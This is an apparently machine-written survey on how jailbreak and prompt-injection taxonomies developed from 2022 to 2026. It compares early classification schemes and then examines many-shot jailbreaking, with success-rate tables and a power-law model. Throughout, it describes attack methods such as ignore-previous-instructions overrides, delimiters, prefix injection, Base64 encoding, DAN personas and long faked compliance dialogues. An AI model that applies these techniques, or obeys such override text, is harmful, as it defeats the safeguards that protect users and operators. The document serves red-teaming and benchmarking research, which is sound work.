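# How jailbreak taxonomies changed as attacks moved from single chat prompts to long contexts, multi-turn conversations and agents

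## What is a jailbreak taxonomy, and what does it mean for one to drift?

A jailbreak taxonomy is a set of categories for the ways people get a language model to break its rules, along with criteria for sorting attacks into them. The first ones date from 2022 and 2023, when the usual target was a chatbot, a program in which a person types a message, called a prompt, and a language model replies. Since then, developers have given models far more text to read and connected them to email, browsers and code. The categories have changed too, but people disagree about how much of that change is due to the new systems.

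A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. Its developer then adds safety training, which is further training on model answers and human ratings that teaches it, among other things, to refuse harmful requests. A company that builds a product on the model usually writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before the conversation, such as "act as a financial assistant" or "be concise". The system prompt, the conversation and any documents must all fit in the context window, the amount of text the model can read at once, counted in word fragments called tokens. A tool is an outside program the model can call, such as a search engine, a mailbox or a code interpreter. An agent is a model that acts through tools over several steps. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes a loop in which software uses the model's output to choose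 and call a tool, then includes the result in the next prompt.

### Jailbreak and prompt injection

A jailbreak is an input meant to make a model produce what its safety training taught it to refuse. Prompt injection is attacker text that overrides the instructions of an application or its user. Injection works because a model receives instructions and data in one stream of text. NIST compares this flaw to the one behind SQL injection, an attack in which a database runs commands that someone typed into a field meant for data.

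*Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022), the post that named the attack, reproduced a harmless example from Riley Goodside. The model was instructed to translate a sentence from English to French, but the sentence told it to ignore that instruction and give a joke phrase as the translation, and it did. The attack didn't involve bypassing safety training, so it is an injection and not a jailbreak. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), whose title is short for "systematization of knowledge", a structured survey in the security field, points to the "grandma" exploit as the reverse case. This exploit is a role-play that appeals to affection for a grandmother. When sent to a model with no system prompt, it is a jailbreak but not an injection, because there is no application instruction to override. An attack can also be both, as when someone hides a harmful request in a document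 that an assistant is about to summarize.

They write the model's input as *C* = ⟨*s*, *u*, *d*⟩, where *s* is the system prompt, *u* is the user's message and *d* is the data (retrieved documents, web pages, tool outputs and stored memories). A direct injection puts the attacker's text in *u*, and an indirect injection puts it in *d*. Safety training is not part of *C* because its effects are stored in the model's parameters. A jailbreak targets the behavior learned in safety training, while an injection targets how the model ranks one piece of text over another.

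Writers disagree about whether jailbreaking is a kind of prompt injection. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, described jailbreaking as a process that uses prompt injection, which would make every jailbreak an injection. Schulhoff (2024), in *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking*, reported holding that view until a conversation on X "completely changed my mind". A month later, Willison (2024) was still seeing people say "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. NIST classes jailbreaking as a direct prompting attack, meaning one from the system's main user, but its list of indirect injection techniques also includes jailbreaking. In February 2026, Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) again treated jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*,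 written for the benchmarking consortium MLCommons.

The overlap view of Damianakis and Psounis fits the cases best. The subset view does not easily accommodate the grandmother and the bare model, and NIST's definition does not easily accommodate the harmful request in the document. The choice of view also affects how people count attacks. Damianakis and Psounis took 24 templates from one agent benchmark for their collection of prompt injections, and 20 of them turned out to be jailbreaks aimed at safety training.

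### Codebooks and units of coding

A taxonomy can be just a list of names, but people need a codebook to apply it to real attacks. A codebook contains the written definitions and decision rules that a person or a model uses to label each record. For example, Damianakis and Psounis's codebook puts personas given to the model and roles claimed by a human in separate classes, and it requires annotators to decode any hidden text before they apply the remaining tests. Without rules this detailed, two careful people will label the same prompt differently, and a comparison between years may reflect little more than differences between annotators.

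The codebook also fixes the unit of coding, the thing that gets one label, and practice varies widely. Liu and colleagues labeled whole prompts and let a prompt carry several patterns, so the shares of their three broad types add up to about 122 percent. Maple and colleagues also label whole prompts but require exactly one category for each, and they set aside prompts that blend techniques with none clearly dominant. Those two rules would give different shares for the same prompts, with no change in what attackers did. Damianakis and Psounis label spans, the shortest stretches of text that do one job in the attack. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) codes 116 research papers, each as one unit, so its counts track what researchers wrote about.

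The unit of labeling matters even more for later attacks. In gradual escalation, an attacker reaches a forbidden request through a series of turns that each look acceptable, so a coder who sees one prompt at a time may find nothing to label. Maple and colleagues leave such attacks out, partly because single instances are harder to label when they depend on the state of the conversation. To capture the whole attack, the unit has to be a conversation, and for an agent it may have to be the entire run, including every tool call.

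### The axes

An axis is a single property by which a taxonomy sorts attacks. Suppose an assistant can read a person's email and send messages, a setting close to the running example in Damianakis and Psounis. An outsider posing as the person's manager sends an email that asks the assistant to forward meeting notes to an outside address. This attack has a position on at least six axes.

| Axis | What it records | The meeting-notes email |
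|---|---|---|
| Construction | How the attack text is built, apart from what it asks for and how it arrives | A claim of authority in ordinary prose |
| Delivery | Channel, file type, hiding, spread over turns | Indirect, in the body of one email |
| Goal | What the attacker wants | Private notes sent outside |
| Search method | How the attacker found the wording | Writing by hand |
| Cause of failure | Why the model gave way | Weak separation of instructions from data |
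| Target | The part of the system under attack | The exchange between agent and email tool |

The literature usually attributes successful jailbreaks to two causes, both of which NIST explains. Competing objectives arise when something the model learned to do, such as following the user's instructions or staying in a role, conflicts with its safety training. Mismatched generalization arises when the model can understand an input that its safety training didn't cover. The standard example is a request in a rare language or a simple cipher.

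The goal axis also requires separating hazards from attacks, as Maple and colleagues do. Hazards are the kinds of harm that could result, and attacks are the means of causing that harm. One attack mechanism can lead to many hazards, and several mechanisms can lead to the same hazard. A list of forbidden topics therefore can't replace a list of attacks, although both are called taxonomies.

Published taxonomies often switch criteria partway through. NIST divides direct prompting techniques by search method (optimization, manual work, an attacking model), then divides only the manual branch by cause of failure, so an enciphered request generated by a program could go in two places. *SoK* (2026), which covers jailbreaks of agents, sorts attacks by target when the attacker has no access to the model's internals and by search method when the attacker does. Taxonomies also disagree when they use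 the same criterion. NIST classifies the goal of a jailbreak as enabling misuse, which it keeps separate from integrity violations, while *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* classifies the goal as integrity. Two taxonomies from different years will therefore differ in ways that have nothing to do with time.

### Three kinds of drift

Drift is change over time in a field's attack categories, their definitions, or the share of attacks in each category. Each kind of change requires different evidence.

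The simplest kind of drift is the addition of a new category. Many-shot prompting fills a long context with invented examples of a model complying, so that the model continues the pattern. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* treats it as a class that long-context deployments made possible. The *SoK* category for attacks on an agent's memory would likewise be empty if every system forgot each conversation when it ended.

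Redefinition is harder to notice because the name stays the same. "Jailbreak" is an example. In 2023, Liu and colleagues judged success by whether ChatGPT's answer contained prohibited content. By 2026, *SoK* used the same word for attacks that reach an agent's planning, memory, tool use and messages to other agents. A chart of "jailbreaks per year" that spans both definitions would count only bad answers in the earlier years, but also bad actions in the later ones.

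Finally, the share of attacks in each category can change while the categories and their definitions stay the same. This matters because people read test results as facts about models. Suppose role-play prompts succeed against a model 10 percent of the time and enciphered prompts succeed 50 percent of the time (the numbers are invented). On a test with 80 role-play prompts and 20 enciphered ones, the attack success rate, here the share of attempts that achieve their goal, is 18 percent. On a test split evenly between the two, it is 30 percent, so the model looks much weaker even though it hasn't changed. Running the same tests in the opposite order would make it look stronger, and Maple and colleagues warn that such an apparent gain in robustness may come from a different mix of attacks.

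One kind of drift can also distort measurements of another. When a new category takes records from the old ones, their shares fall even if attackers' behavior hasn't changed. Maple and colleagues want taxonomies to grow only at the lowest level, with the upper categories keeping their meaning and old records staying where they are. This protects comparisons over time but preserves early mistakes. The alternative is to relabel the old records under the new codebook, which requires having kept those records.

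Even a stable codebook can only classify the attacks that were collected. Maple and colleagues note that informal collections overrepresent famous role-play templates and miss less visible techniques. Damianakis and Psounis add that the largest datasets remain private, including the raw logs of one public prompt-injection game with more than 40 million submissions. A change in an attack type's share of the published data may therefore reflect a change in what gets published.

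### Two hypotheses

One explanation of drift is that taxonomies change as the systems under attack change. When developers add a longer context, memory or tools, attackers exploit the addition, and a category for the new attacks appears afterwards. Work on agents tends to assume something like this. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey, contrasts older jailbreaks, which relied mainly on a single prompt, with attacks on agents, whose many rounds of interaction allow gradual manipulation. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* links the 2026 edition of a widely used risk list to the spread of agents and retrieval. These sources offer some support for the explanation, but a survey of agents would naturally group attacks by the parts of an agent, regardless of what the attack texts have in common.

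The rival hypothesis is that there is a stable space of attacks, which taxonomies gradually map. Damianakis and Psounis state it most fully. They argue that effective injections follow a fairly small number of recurring constructions, which they group into six classes, and that poisoned tool descriptions and poisoned memories are new channels for familiar constructions. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) offers limited support. Its detector could recognize most of the attacks in its tests from stored descriptions of known strategies, and recent attacks on reasoning models often kept recognizable patterns, such as padding made of harmless reasoning. But for PAIR and TAP, automated attacks that repeatedly refine their own prompts, analysis of the particular prompt was more informative than the stored strategies. The detector also improves by absorbing new examples, which it would need to do less if the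 space were already well mapped.

The hypotheses predict different later taxonomies. If taxonomies follow changes in systems, a category should appear after the feature it depends on has come into use, and each category's share of attacks should shift as deployment shifts. Categories from 2023 should fail to classify attacks against agents, because the systems they were based on lacked the property that matters. Two taxonomies of the same kind of system should resemble each other even if they were written years apart.

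If jailbreak taxonomies describe a stable underlying space of attacks, later ones should mostly add finer divisions and new channels, and new attack constructions should become rare. An attack on an agent should break down into parts already known from chatbots. Categories named late should also appear, unlabeled, in early records, which a researcher could check by applying a 2026 codebook to prompts collected in 2023.

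Damianakis and Psounis would add a seventh class to their taxonomy only for a mechanism that none of the six covers and that cannot be recast as a technique within one of them. The mechanism would also have to recur in at least three independent public sources or incidents and require its own defense. These criteria make their six-class claim testable, but they are strict, and a truly new mechanism could take some time to meet them. The taxonomy also excludes channel and turn structure, which they classify as delivery, so much of what a new system adds cannot count against the claim. Evidence could therefore refute only a narrower claim, that the text contains nothing new once delivery is set aside.

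Neither hypothesis accounts for the different purposes people have when they write taxonomies. Maple and colleagues observe that governance bodies sort by harm because they keep risk registers, engineers sort by component because someone has to be responsible for each fix, and benchmark builders need categories they can turn into test prompts. If prompt collectors wrote a field's early taxonomies and agent engineers wrote its later ones, the taxonomies would drift even if attackers had sent the same texts throughout. Comparing taxonomies built for the same purpose removes some of this effect, and applying one codebook to old and new records removes more.

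## What did the taxonomies of 2022 and 2023 contain?

Seven schemes published between November 2022 and November 2023 show how researchers first sorted attacks on language models. Three concern applications, where a developer's instructions surround what the user types. Three concern chatbots, mostly ChatGPT. The seventh comes from interviews with people who attacked models, some professionally and most out of curiosity.

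### Attacks on single-task applications

The earliest scheme appeared about two weeks before ChatGPT. In *Ignore Previous Prompt*, Perez and Ribeiro (2022) attacked GPT-3, an OpenAI model. Developers were building it into products by giving it one standing instruction, such as to correct the grammar of whatever the user typed. The paper named two attacks. In goal hijacking, the user's text makes the model print a phrase of the attacker's choice instead of following the developer's instruction. In prompt leaking, the user's text makes the model reveal that instruction.

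They generated the attacks with a program that combined an order to disregard earlier instructions, a row of delimiter characters to separate that order from the developer's text, and the phrase to print. They inserted the results into 35 application prompts from OpenAI's examples page and varied one part at a time. Against text-davinci-002, a GPT-3 version of 2022, goal hijacking succeeded in 43.6 percent of attempts without delimiters and in 58.6 percent with ten delimiter characters. Despite this difference, they named both attack categories after the attacker's goal and treated delimiters only as an experimental setting.

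Rao, Vashistha and colleagues (2023), in *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience*, kept the same setting and formalized it. An application's correct output is *y* = *M*(*p*.*x*), where *M* is the model, *p* is the developer's prompt, *x* is the user's input, and the dot joins the two texts. They define a jailbreak as any malicious input that makes the output depart from what the developer intended. In their worked example, the attack makes an English-to-Spanish translator produce Hindi. This doesn't involve safety training, so it fits the definition of prompt injection better.

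They sorted attacks on two independent axes, technique and intent. Their five levels of technique are loose analogies with the levels at which linguists study language:

- Orthographic techniques change the script or encoding of the text, for example with a simple cipher.
- Lexical techniques depend on particular words or strings, including machine-generated ones that look like gibberish.
- Morpho-syntactic techniques exploit the structure of a sentence, typically by leaving it unfinished for the model to complete.
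- Semantic techniques work through plain meaning. The attacker may tell the model to drop its task, or give it wrongly labeled examples that change what the task appears to be.
- Pragmatic techniques depend on context and social meaning, as in role-play, pleading, or a harmful task dressed up as a harmless one.

The intents are information leakage, misaligned content and degraded performance. Rao and colleagues kept intent separate from effect, since an attack meant to leak a prompt might only stop the model from responding. They reviewed published techniques and fitted them into the linguistic levels, rather than deriving the categories by labelling real attacks. To test models on four tasks, they generated 3,700 prompts from templates.

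*Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) drew on far more material, over 600,000 prompts that more than 2,800 people submitted to a public competition. They attacked GPT-3, ChatGPT and FLAN-T5-XXL, a freely downloadable model. In each of ten challenges, competitors filled a gap in a developer's prompt to try to make the model print a set phrase or reveal a hidden key. Because the organizers fixed the goal, the prompts varied mostly in how they were constructed.

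The scoring rules also affected the prompts people wrote. A successful prompt of |*p*| tokens on a challenge of difficulty *d* earned *d* × (100,000 − |*p*|) points, doubled if the target was ChatGPT. Prompts grew longer during the contest, then shrank as teams trimmed them before the deadline. The organizers suspect that prompts grew because of an attack they call context overflow. ChatGPT tended to keep writing after the required phrase, which spoiled the answer, so one team padded its input with thousands of tokens until the model had room for only a few more. Because the attack requires nearly filling the context window, it would be much less practical against a model with a far larger one.

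Schulhoff and colleagues built their list of 29 techniques by gathering techniques from earlier papers, merging duplicates, adding attacks first seen in the competition, and settling on one definition for each. They then broke the techniques into components and recorded which were kinds of others and which were parts of others. For instance, a typo is a kind of obfuscation, and a "special case" attack contains a simple instruction. Their list includes delimiters as a separate technique.

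They also estimated how common each technique was by giving GPT-4 the definitions and having it label 1,000 prompts. Its labels matched their own about 75 percent of the time. Simple and compound instructions occurred in almost every prompt, so those labels do little to distinguish one prompt from another. According to the paper's main text, the next most common technique was ordering the model to ignore the earlier context, but according to a chart caption, it was continuing that context. Either could be right, because about one label in four is in doubt.

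### Prompts written for chatbots

Liu and colleagues collected 78 prompts that ChatGPT users had shared on jailbreakchat.com, covering February 11 to April 27, 2023. Each was a template with a gap for a forbidden question, which made it possible to code the prompt's structure separately from the question inserted into it.

They knew of no existing taxonomy of jailbreaks, so they used open coding, a qualitative research method in which coders develop the categories as they read. They started with eight patterns from an online guide to prompting. Three of the authors labeled the prompts independently, then met to compare labels, settle differences and look for faults in the categories. They merged some patterns, created others where needed, and labeled the prompts again. After a second comparison, they agreed on ten patterns, which they grouped into three types by the intention behind the prompt.

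In pretending, the user changes the setting of the conversation but still asks the forbidden question. Its patterns are character role play, assumed responsibility and research experiment. In attention shifting, the user also changes the task, so that the model gives the answer while continuing a text, reasoning through a problem, working out what a program would print or translating. In privilege escalation, the user claims to lift the restrictions outright, through an imaginary superior model, an administrator mode or a simulated jailbreak.

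Independent labeling in the first round is useful because disagreements expose vague definitions. The final agreement is weaker evidence that the categories are clear, because the coders reached it after discussion and on the same 78 prompts they had used to build the categories. Their description of the procedure doesn't include their initial rate of agreement. The paper defines each pattern in a single line, with fuller descriptions on a website. Several of the one-line definitions end with the statement that the prompt leads to exploitable outputs, which is true of any successful jailbreak. A new coder with only the paper would have trouble distinguishing "assumed responsibility" from "character role play".

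Pretending appeared in 76 of the 78 prompts because, according to Liu and colleagues, it is easy to write and effective. Their counts of test attempts imply that character role play appeared in about 70 prompts and assumed responsibility in about 62, while six of the ten patterns appeared in only one or two prompts each.

For *Do Anything Now* (2023), Shen, Chen and colleagues collected prompts much more widely. The first version of their study covered 6,387 prompts from six months. The expanded version covers 15,140 prompts from December 2022 to December 2023, taken from 14 sources on Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and open datasets. They classed 1,405 of these as jailbreaks, mostly because the people who posted them had tagged them that way. As a check, three people labeled a sample of 400 prompts as jailbreak or regular. Their Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0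 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.925. This supports the distinction between jailbreaks and regular prompts, but the check did not test the categories within the jailbreaks.

Shen and colleagues used an algorithm to produce those categories. For every pair of jailbreaks, they computed a similarity score from the Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character edits needed to turn one text into the other. They linked pairs that scored above 0.5 and used a standard method to find densely linked groups in the network. This produced 131 groups, which they call communities. About nine in ten had fewer than nine prompts. The researchers read the prompts in the 11 largest and named each community.

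Character edits measure shared wording, so the communities reflect common ancestry more than type of attack. Prompts copied from the same original usually fall into the same community even if one adds a new trick, and prompts that use the same trick in different words usually fall into different communities. The Basic community holds the original DAN ("do anything now") prompt, which tells ChatGPT to play a character exempt from OpenAI's rules. Prompts in the Advanced community combine an order to disregard earlier instructions, a claimed developer mode, deception and a demand that the model always answer. Liu and colleagues would have split such a prompt among several patterns.

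These communities have the advantage of being dated. Basic began in January 2023 and stopped spreading after October, possibly because OpenAI kept patching against it. Two others, Exception and Narrative, appeared only after May 2023 and only on FlowGPT, a prompt-sharing website. Reddit and Discord had dominated in earlier months, but from September onward such websites supplied about three quarters or more of the jailbreaks. So the mix of attacks shifted within a year, while the attacks were still prompts for chat models. Patches and a new place to share prompts may have been enough to shift it.

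In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) classified jailbreaks by why they work. Reasoning from how developers train models, they proposed the two causes introduced earlier, competing objectives and mismatched generalization. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) later extended this account by examining which domains of language each stage of training covers.

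Wei and colleagues tested their proposed causes by building attacks to exploit each one, then changing the detail that should make the attack work. One attack, prefix injection, tells the model to begin its reply with words of eager agreement, which a refusal would be unlikely to follow. Under this attack, an early 2023 version of GPT-4 gave an on-topic answer to 22 percent of 32 harmful requests. When the required opening was a neutral greeting, the figure fell to 6 percent. Another attack, which forbids the usual wording of a refusal, worked on 25 percent of the requests, but on none when its rules were reversed. These comparisons show that the particular instructions matter. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the results support the proposed cause only indirectly, because outsiders could not inspect the models or their training.

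The authors tested 30 methods in all, including the altered versions and a control that sent each request unchanged. They read the replies and labeled each one as a refusal, an on-topic answer or unclear. They assigned methods to causes based on how the methods were designed, and some of the strongest methods used both causes. In effect, the scheme gives reasons why an attack might work but has no rule for assigning a whole prompt to one category.

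A taxonomy's categories may depend on which models were tested. Wei and colleagues encoded 32 harmful requests in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. GPT-4 gave on-topic answers to 34 percent of them. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a less capable model, did so for 3 percent, and 91 percent of its replies were unclear, apparently because it could not read the encoding. Encoding became an important class of attack when models became able to read it, so a researcher who had tested only GPT-3.5 Turbo might have left it out of a taxonomy.

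### Attackers' own accounts

Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023), in *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, studied the people who attack language models rather than the prompts they use. In December 2022 and January 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release, they interviewed 28 people found through online discussions and personal referrals. They asked interviewees to share their screens and demonstrate an attack where possible, and recorded 1,603 minutes of video.

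They used grounded theory, in which researchers build an explanation from the material and let early interviews guide later ones. Two authors first tagged three interviews together, and one of those interviewees then joined them as a third coder. The three divided ten more interviews among themselves, tagged two jointly to align their use of the tags, and left the last 13 to the first author. This stage, called open coding, produced 265 tags on more than 2,000 highlighted passages. In the next stage, axial coding, they clustered the tags into 16 groups and a remainder. In the last, selective coding, they reviewed the groups and the interviews to decide what belonged in the theory.

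The taxonomy has 12 strategies and 35 techniques under five headings: language, rhetoric, possible worlds, fictionalizing and stratagems. The technique names mostly come from the interviewees, and the strategy names from the researchers. Much of the content overlaps with Liu and colleagues' work, including personas, encodings and claims of authority. But interviews also let Inie and colleagues record what people do between prompts, which the text of a saved prompt would not show. They list regenerating a reply until a bad one appears, starting a fresh session, raising the randomness setting and asking the model for ideas.

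The method has limitations. The researchers deliberately didn't count how many people used each technique, so the taxonomy gives no shares to compare with later years, and one person coded nearly half of the interviews alone. They also expected many of the strategies to be out of date by publication. Their criticism of the HackAPrompt competition is fair, though, because using the same target phrase in almost every challenge may influence which strategies people try.

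### The seven schemes side by side

| Scheme | Material | System attacked | What gets one label | How the categories arose | Categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perez and Ribeiro, 2022 | Inputs assembled by a program | GPT-3 in 35 single-task applications | One input | Defined by the authors | 2 goals |
| Liu and colleagues, 2023 | 78 prompts from one sharing site | ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 | One prompt, which may have several patterns | Independent labeling, comparison, revision, relabeling | 10 patterns in 3 types |
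| Rao and colleagues, 2023 | Published techniques; 3,700 prompts from templates | Applications built on several models | One input | Analogy with linguistics | 5 levels of technique, 3 intents |
| Wei and colleagues, 2023 | 30 methods, most of them built for the study | GPT-4, Claude v1.3, GPT-3.5 Turbo | One reply, for its outcome | Reasoning from how models are trained, then experiments | 2 causes of failure |
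| Shen and colleagues, 2023 | 1,405 prompts from 14 online sources | Mostly ChatGPT | One prompt, in one community | Clustering by shared wording, then naming by hand | 131 communities, 11 of them named |
| Schulhoff and colleagues, 2023 | Earlier papers and over 600,000 competition prompts | GPT-3, ChatGPT and FLAN-T5-XXL behind ten templates | One prompt | Literature review plus new attacks | 29 techniques |
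| Inie and colleagues, 2023 | 28 interviews | Whatever models the interviewees used | One passage of an interview | Open, axial and selective coding | 12 strategies, 35 techniques |

In 2023, Liu, Shen and Wei, with their respective colleagues, all studied attacks on chat models, mostly OpenAI's. Liu's group classified the attacks by pattern of pretense, Shen's by family of wording and Wei's by cause of failure. That they classified attacks on similar systems so differently counts against the simplest version of the idea that taxonomies follow the systems under attack. Their material and their questions seem to have mattered more.

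The taxonomies also used terms inconsistently. Within about a year, goal hijacking acquired several names, meanings and categories. Perez and Ribeiro introduced it as one of two basic attacks, and Rao and colleagues classified it under degraded performance. Schulhoff and colleagues renamed it target phrase generation and classified it under harmful information. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) gives "prompt divergence" as another name for goal hijacking. Inie and colleagues kept the original name but used it more broadly, for redirecting a story from within, and placed it among the fictional strategies. "Virtualization" also had two meanings. Shen and colleagues use it for setting up a fictional world inside a prompt, while Schulhoff and colleagues use it for moving the model into a favorable context over several prompts.

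Rao and colleagues made an early attempt to map other researchers' categories onto their own. They placed eight of the communities from Shen and colleagues in the pragmatic level, which erased the distinctions among them. They listed two of the methods from Wei and colleagues, poems and a restriction on writing style, under both the orthographic and the pragmatic levels. Rao and colleagues allow an attack to combine techniques, but without a written rule for such cases, any count by level would depend on the coder.

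### One message, one user, text output

Most of these schemes describe a single exchange in which one person types one message and a model answers in text, partly because of the methods the researchers used.

Shen and colleagues searched Reddit and Discord for posts in a standard prompt-sharing format and extracted the prompts. An attack that needs several turns, each adapted to the last reply, is hard to post in that format. Wei and colleagues defined a jailbreak as the replacement of one prompt *P* with a modified prompt *P′*, and ruled out any change to the system prompt or the message history. They tested one attack through the system prompt, and noted that it broke this rule. They adapted half of their 32 harmful requests from a collection of red-teaming dialogues, in which testers had tried to provoke harmful answers, and made each a standalone prompt. They listed multi-round attacks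 as an open question.

Rao and colleagues' formula has the same limit. It joins a developer's prompt to an input, and the only actors they describe are developers and users. It has no equivalent of *d*, the separate term for data in the later formula from *SoK*.

The papers also judged success by the model's text. Perez and Ribeiro looked for a printed phrase or a leaked prompt, while Liu, Shen, Wei and their colleagues judged whether an answer was forbidden or on topic. Schulhoff and colleagues came closest to testing an attack on a model that takes actions. They argued that an attacker who can make a model print an exact phrase may also be able to make it send an exact command to a connected tool, but their competition tested only whether the model printed the phrase.

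The clearest exception is gradual escalation, which Inie and colleagues list as "escalating". Their interviewees described it by January 2023, before the earliest prompts in Liu and colleagues' collection. ChatGPT allowed multi-turn conversations from the start, and attackers were already using them when researchers began sorting single prompts. The prompt-based schemes missed these attacks because of how researchers collected their examples.

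Rao et al., Schulhoff et al. and Inie et al. all list placing examples inside a prompt as a technique, though with only a few examples in an ordinary message. The technique already had a name in 2023, but context windows were not yet large enough for hundreds of examples.

Schulhoff and colleagues also included attacks that go beyond a single message. Besides virtualization, they describe recursive attacks, in which the first model's output carries an instruction to a second model that is supposed to check it. They also include indirect injection, citing Greshake and colleagues, who had described it earlier in 2023. *SoK*, by Damianakis and Psounis, classes the HackAPrompt list among early efforts that predate agents and either record observed tricks or derive only a few categories. That is broadly right, although the list's entry for indirect injection covered attacks through web pages.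 The entry had no recorded examples because every prompt in the competition was a direct injection.

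## Why did many-shot prompting appear only after context windows grew?

Many-shot prompting extends a technique that the taxonomies of 2023 already listed, from a few examples in a prompt to hundreds. The examples form a long, made-up conversation between a user and an assistant that ends with the question the attacker wants answered. The model receives the whole conversation as one prompt, so someone labeling prompts would record a single attack.

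### How examples can outweigh safety training

The attack depends on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from the prompt without any change to its parameters. If a prompt lists English words with their French translations and ends with an English word, the model will usually supply the French. The prompt doesn't have to state the task, because the examples make one continuation much more likely than the others. A many-shot prompt uses examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, so that the model will continue the pattern by complying with the final request.

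Safety training makes refusal the most likely reply to a harmful question asked on its own. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) treats each harmful example as evidence against that default. Suppose refusal is initially 10,000 times as likely as compliance, and each example multiplies the odds of compliance by 1.5 (the numbers are invented). After 10 examples, refusal is still about 170 times as likely, but after 23, compliance is the more likely reply. Measured success rates rise more gradually than this, so real examples are probably not equally strong, independent evidence.

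Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, recorded the internal activations of two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, while adding more examples before a fixed harmful question. The activations lay among those for harmful questions, which the models refuse, when there was one example, and among those for harmless questions when there were 16. For the numbers of examples in between, the activations moved in order from the first group toward the second.

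Chen and colleagues argue that reading the examples acts like a temporary round of training on harmful answers. Their derivation approximates this effect by averaging over the examples. This helps explain why the model shifts toward harmful answers, but on its own it doesn't explain why the shift should get stronger as examples accumulate.

### The 2024 experiments

*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) introduced the attack under that name. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced the work in April 2024. Most of the experiments used Claude 2.0, and some also included GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B. The researchers had a model without harmlessness training write the question-and-answer pairs, then tested prompts containing up to 256 of them. The basic attack required API access because ChatGPT and Claude.ai did not let users insert invented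 earlier turns into a conversation.

"Many-shot Jailbreaking" tested three kinds of behavior: help with misuse, yes-or-no answers that express malign personality traits, and insults in reply to harmless questions. The table below shows the share of misuse questions to which Claude 2.0 gave a harmful answer. The second column gives the estimated prompt length, explained below.

| Examples | Approximate tokens | Violent or hateful | Deceptive | Discriminatory | Illegal or regulated goods |
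|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,000 | 0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| 16 | 4,100 | 0% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| 32 | 8,200 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 64 | 16,400 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
| 128 | 32,800 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 52,500 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

The examples had to be varied but did not have to match the final question. When all of them concerned discrimination, Claude 2.0 still refused questions about deception. When they came from every category except deception, the attack worked about as well as with matching examples.

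Anil and colleagues also ran the attack on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. With 128 examples, it succeeded on 31 percent of the requests they used. Of the earlier attacks they compared, the automated attack PAIR had the highest success rate against Claude 2.0, at 2 percent.

### How many examples fit in a window?

The token estimates come from *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (2025), in which Kim, Lee and colleagues built sets of examples to fill a window of 128K (131,072) tokens. One set needed 512 examples, an average of 256 tokens each. At that length, a prompt with 256 examples takes 65,536 tokens, close to the longest prompts in the 2024 experiments, which ran to nearly 70,000.

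According to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a context window held about 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023. About 16 examples would fit, leaving almost no room for the question or the answer. In the table, the attack barely begins to work at 16 examples. A researcher who tried the longest prompt an early 2023 chatbot accepted could reasonably have concluded that examples were a weak technique.

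Windows grew quickly after that. The June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 that Anil and colleagues tested had a 16K-token window, enough for about 60 examples. Claude 2.0, also from 2023, accepted their prompts of nearly 70,000 tokens, so the full attack became possible during that year. By April 2024, some models accepted at least a million tokens, enough for about 3,900 examples. *When Refusals Fail* (December 2025) tested agents on models with windows of one to two million tokens. The largest of these could hold about 7,800 examples, some 30 times as many as the 2024 experiments used.

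These figures depend heavily on the length of an example. Examples in Kim and colleagues' other sets work out at 64 to 1,024 tokens each, so an early 2023 window could have held about 60 short examples or only four long ones. Examples with yes-or-no answers are shorter still. Anil and colleagues report that around 128 of them were enough to make all five models give answers expressing psychopathy, including Llama 2, whose window was 4,096 tokens. If all 128 fitted in that window, they averaged at most 32 tokens. The attack may therefore have been possible with one-word answers before windows grew. Larger windows were necessary to fit many examples with long, detailed answers, which matter most for misuse.

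### The power law

Success rates are a poor guide to the early part of the curve because they stay near zero. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured the probability that a model assigned to particular harmful answers. They found that it followed a power law:

−E[log *P*(harmful response | *n* examples)] = *C* × *n*^(−*α*) + *K*

Here *n* is the number of examples, *P* is the probability of the harmful response, and E is an average over test questions and sets of examples. The left side is a loss, which falls as the harmful response becomes more likely. *C* sets the starting height of the curve, *α* sets how fast it falls, and *K* is the level it approaches when *n* is very large. If *K* is zero, the curve is a straight line on a graph with two logarithmic axes, where *C* sets its intercept and *α* sets its steepness.

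Suppose a harmful answer is one word long, with invented values of *C* = 10, *α* = 0.5 and *K* = 0. With one example, the loss is 10 and the probability of the answer is *e*^(−10), or about 0.005 percent. With 16 examples, the loss is 2.5 and the probability is 8 percent. With 256, the loss is 0.625 and the probability is 54 percent. The same formula gives all three results, although only the last would look like a reliable attack.

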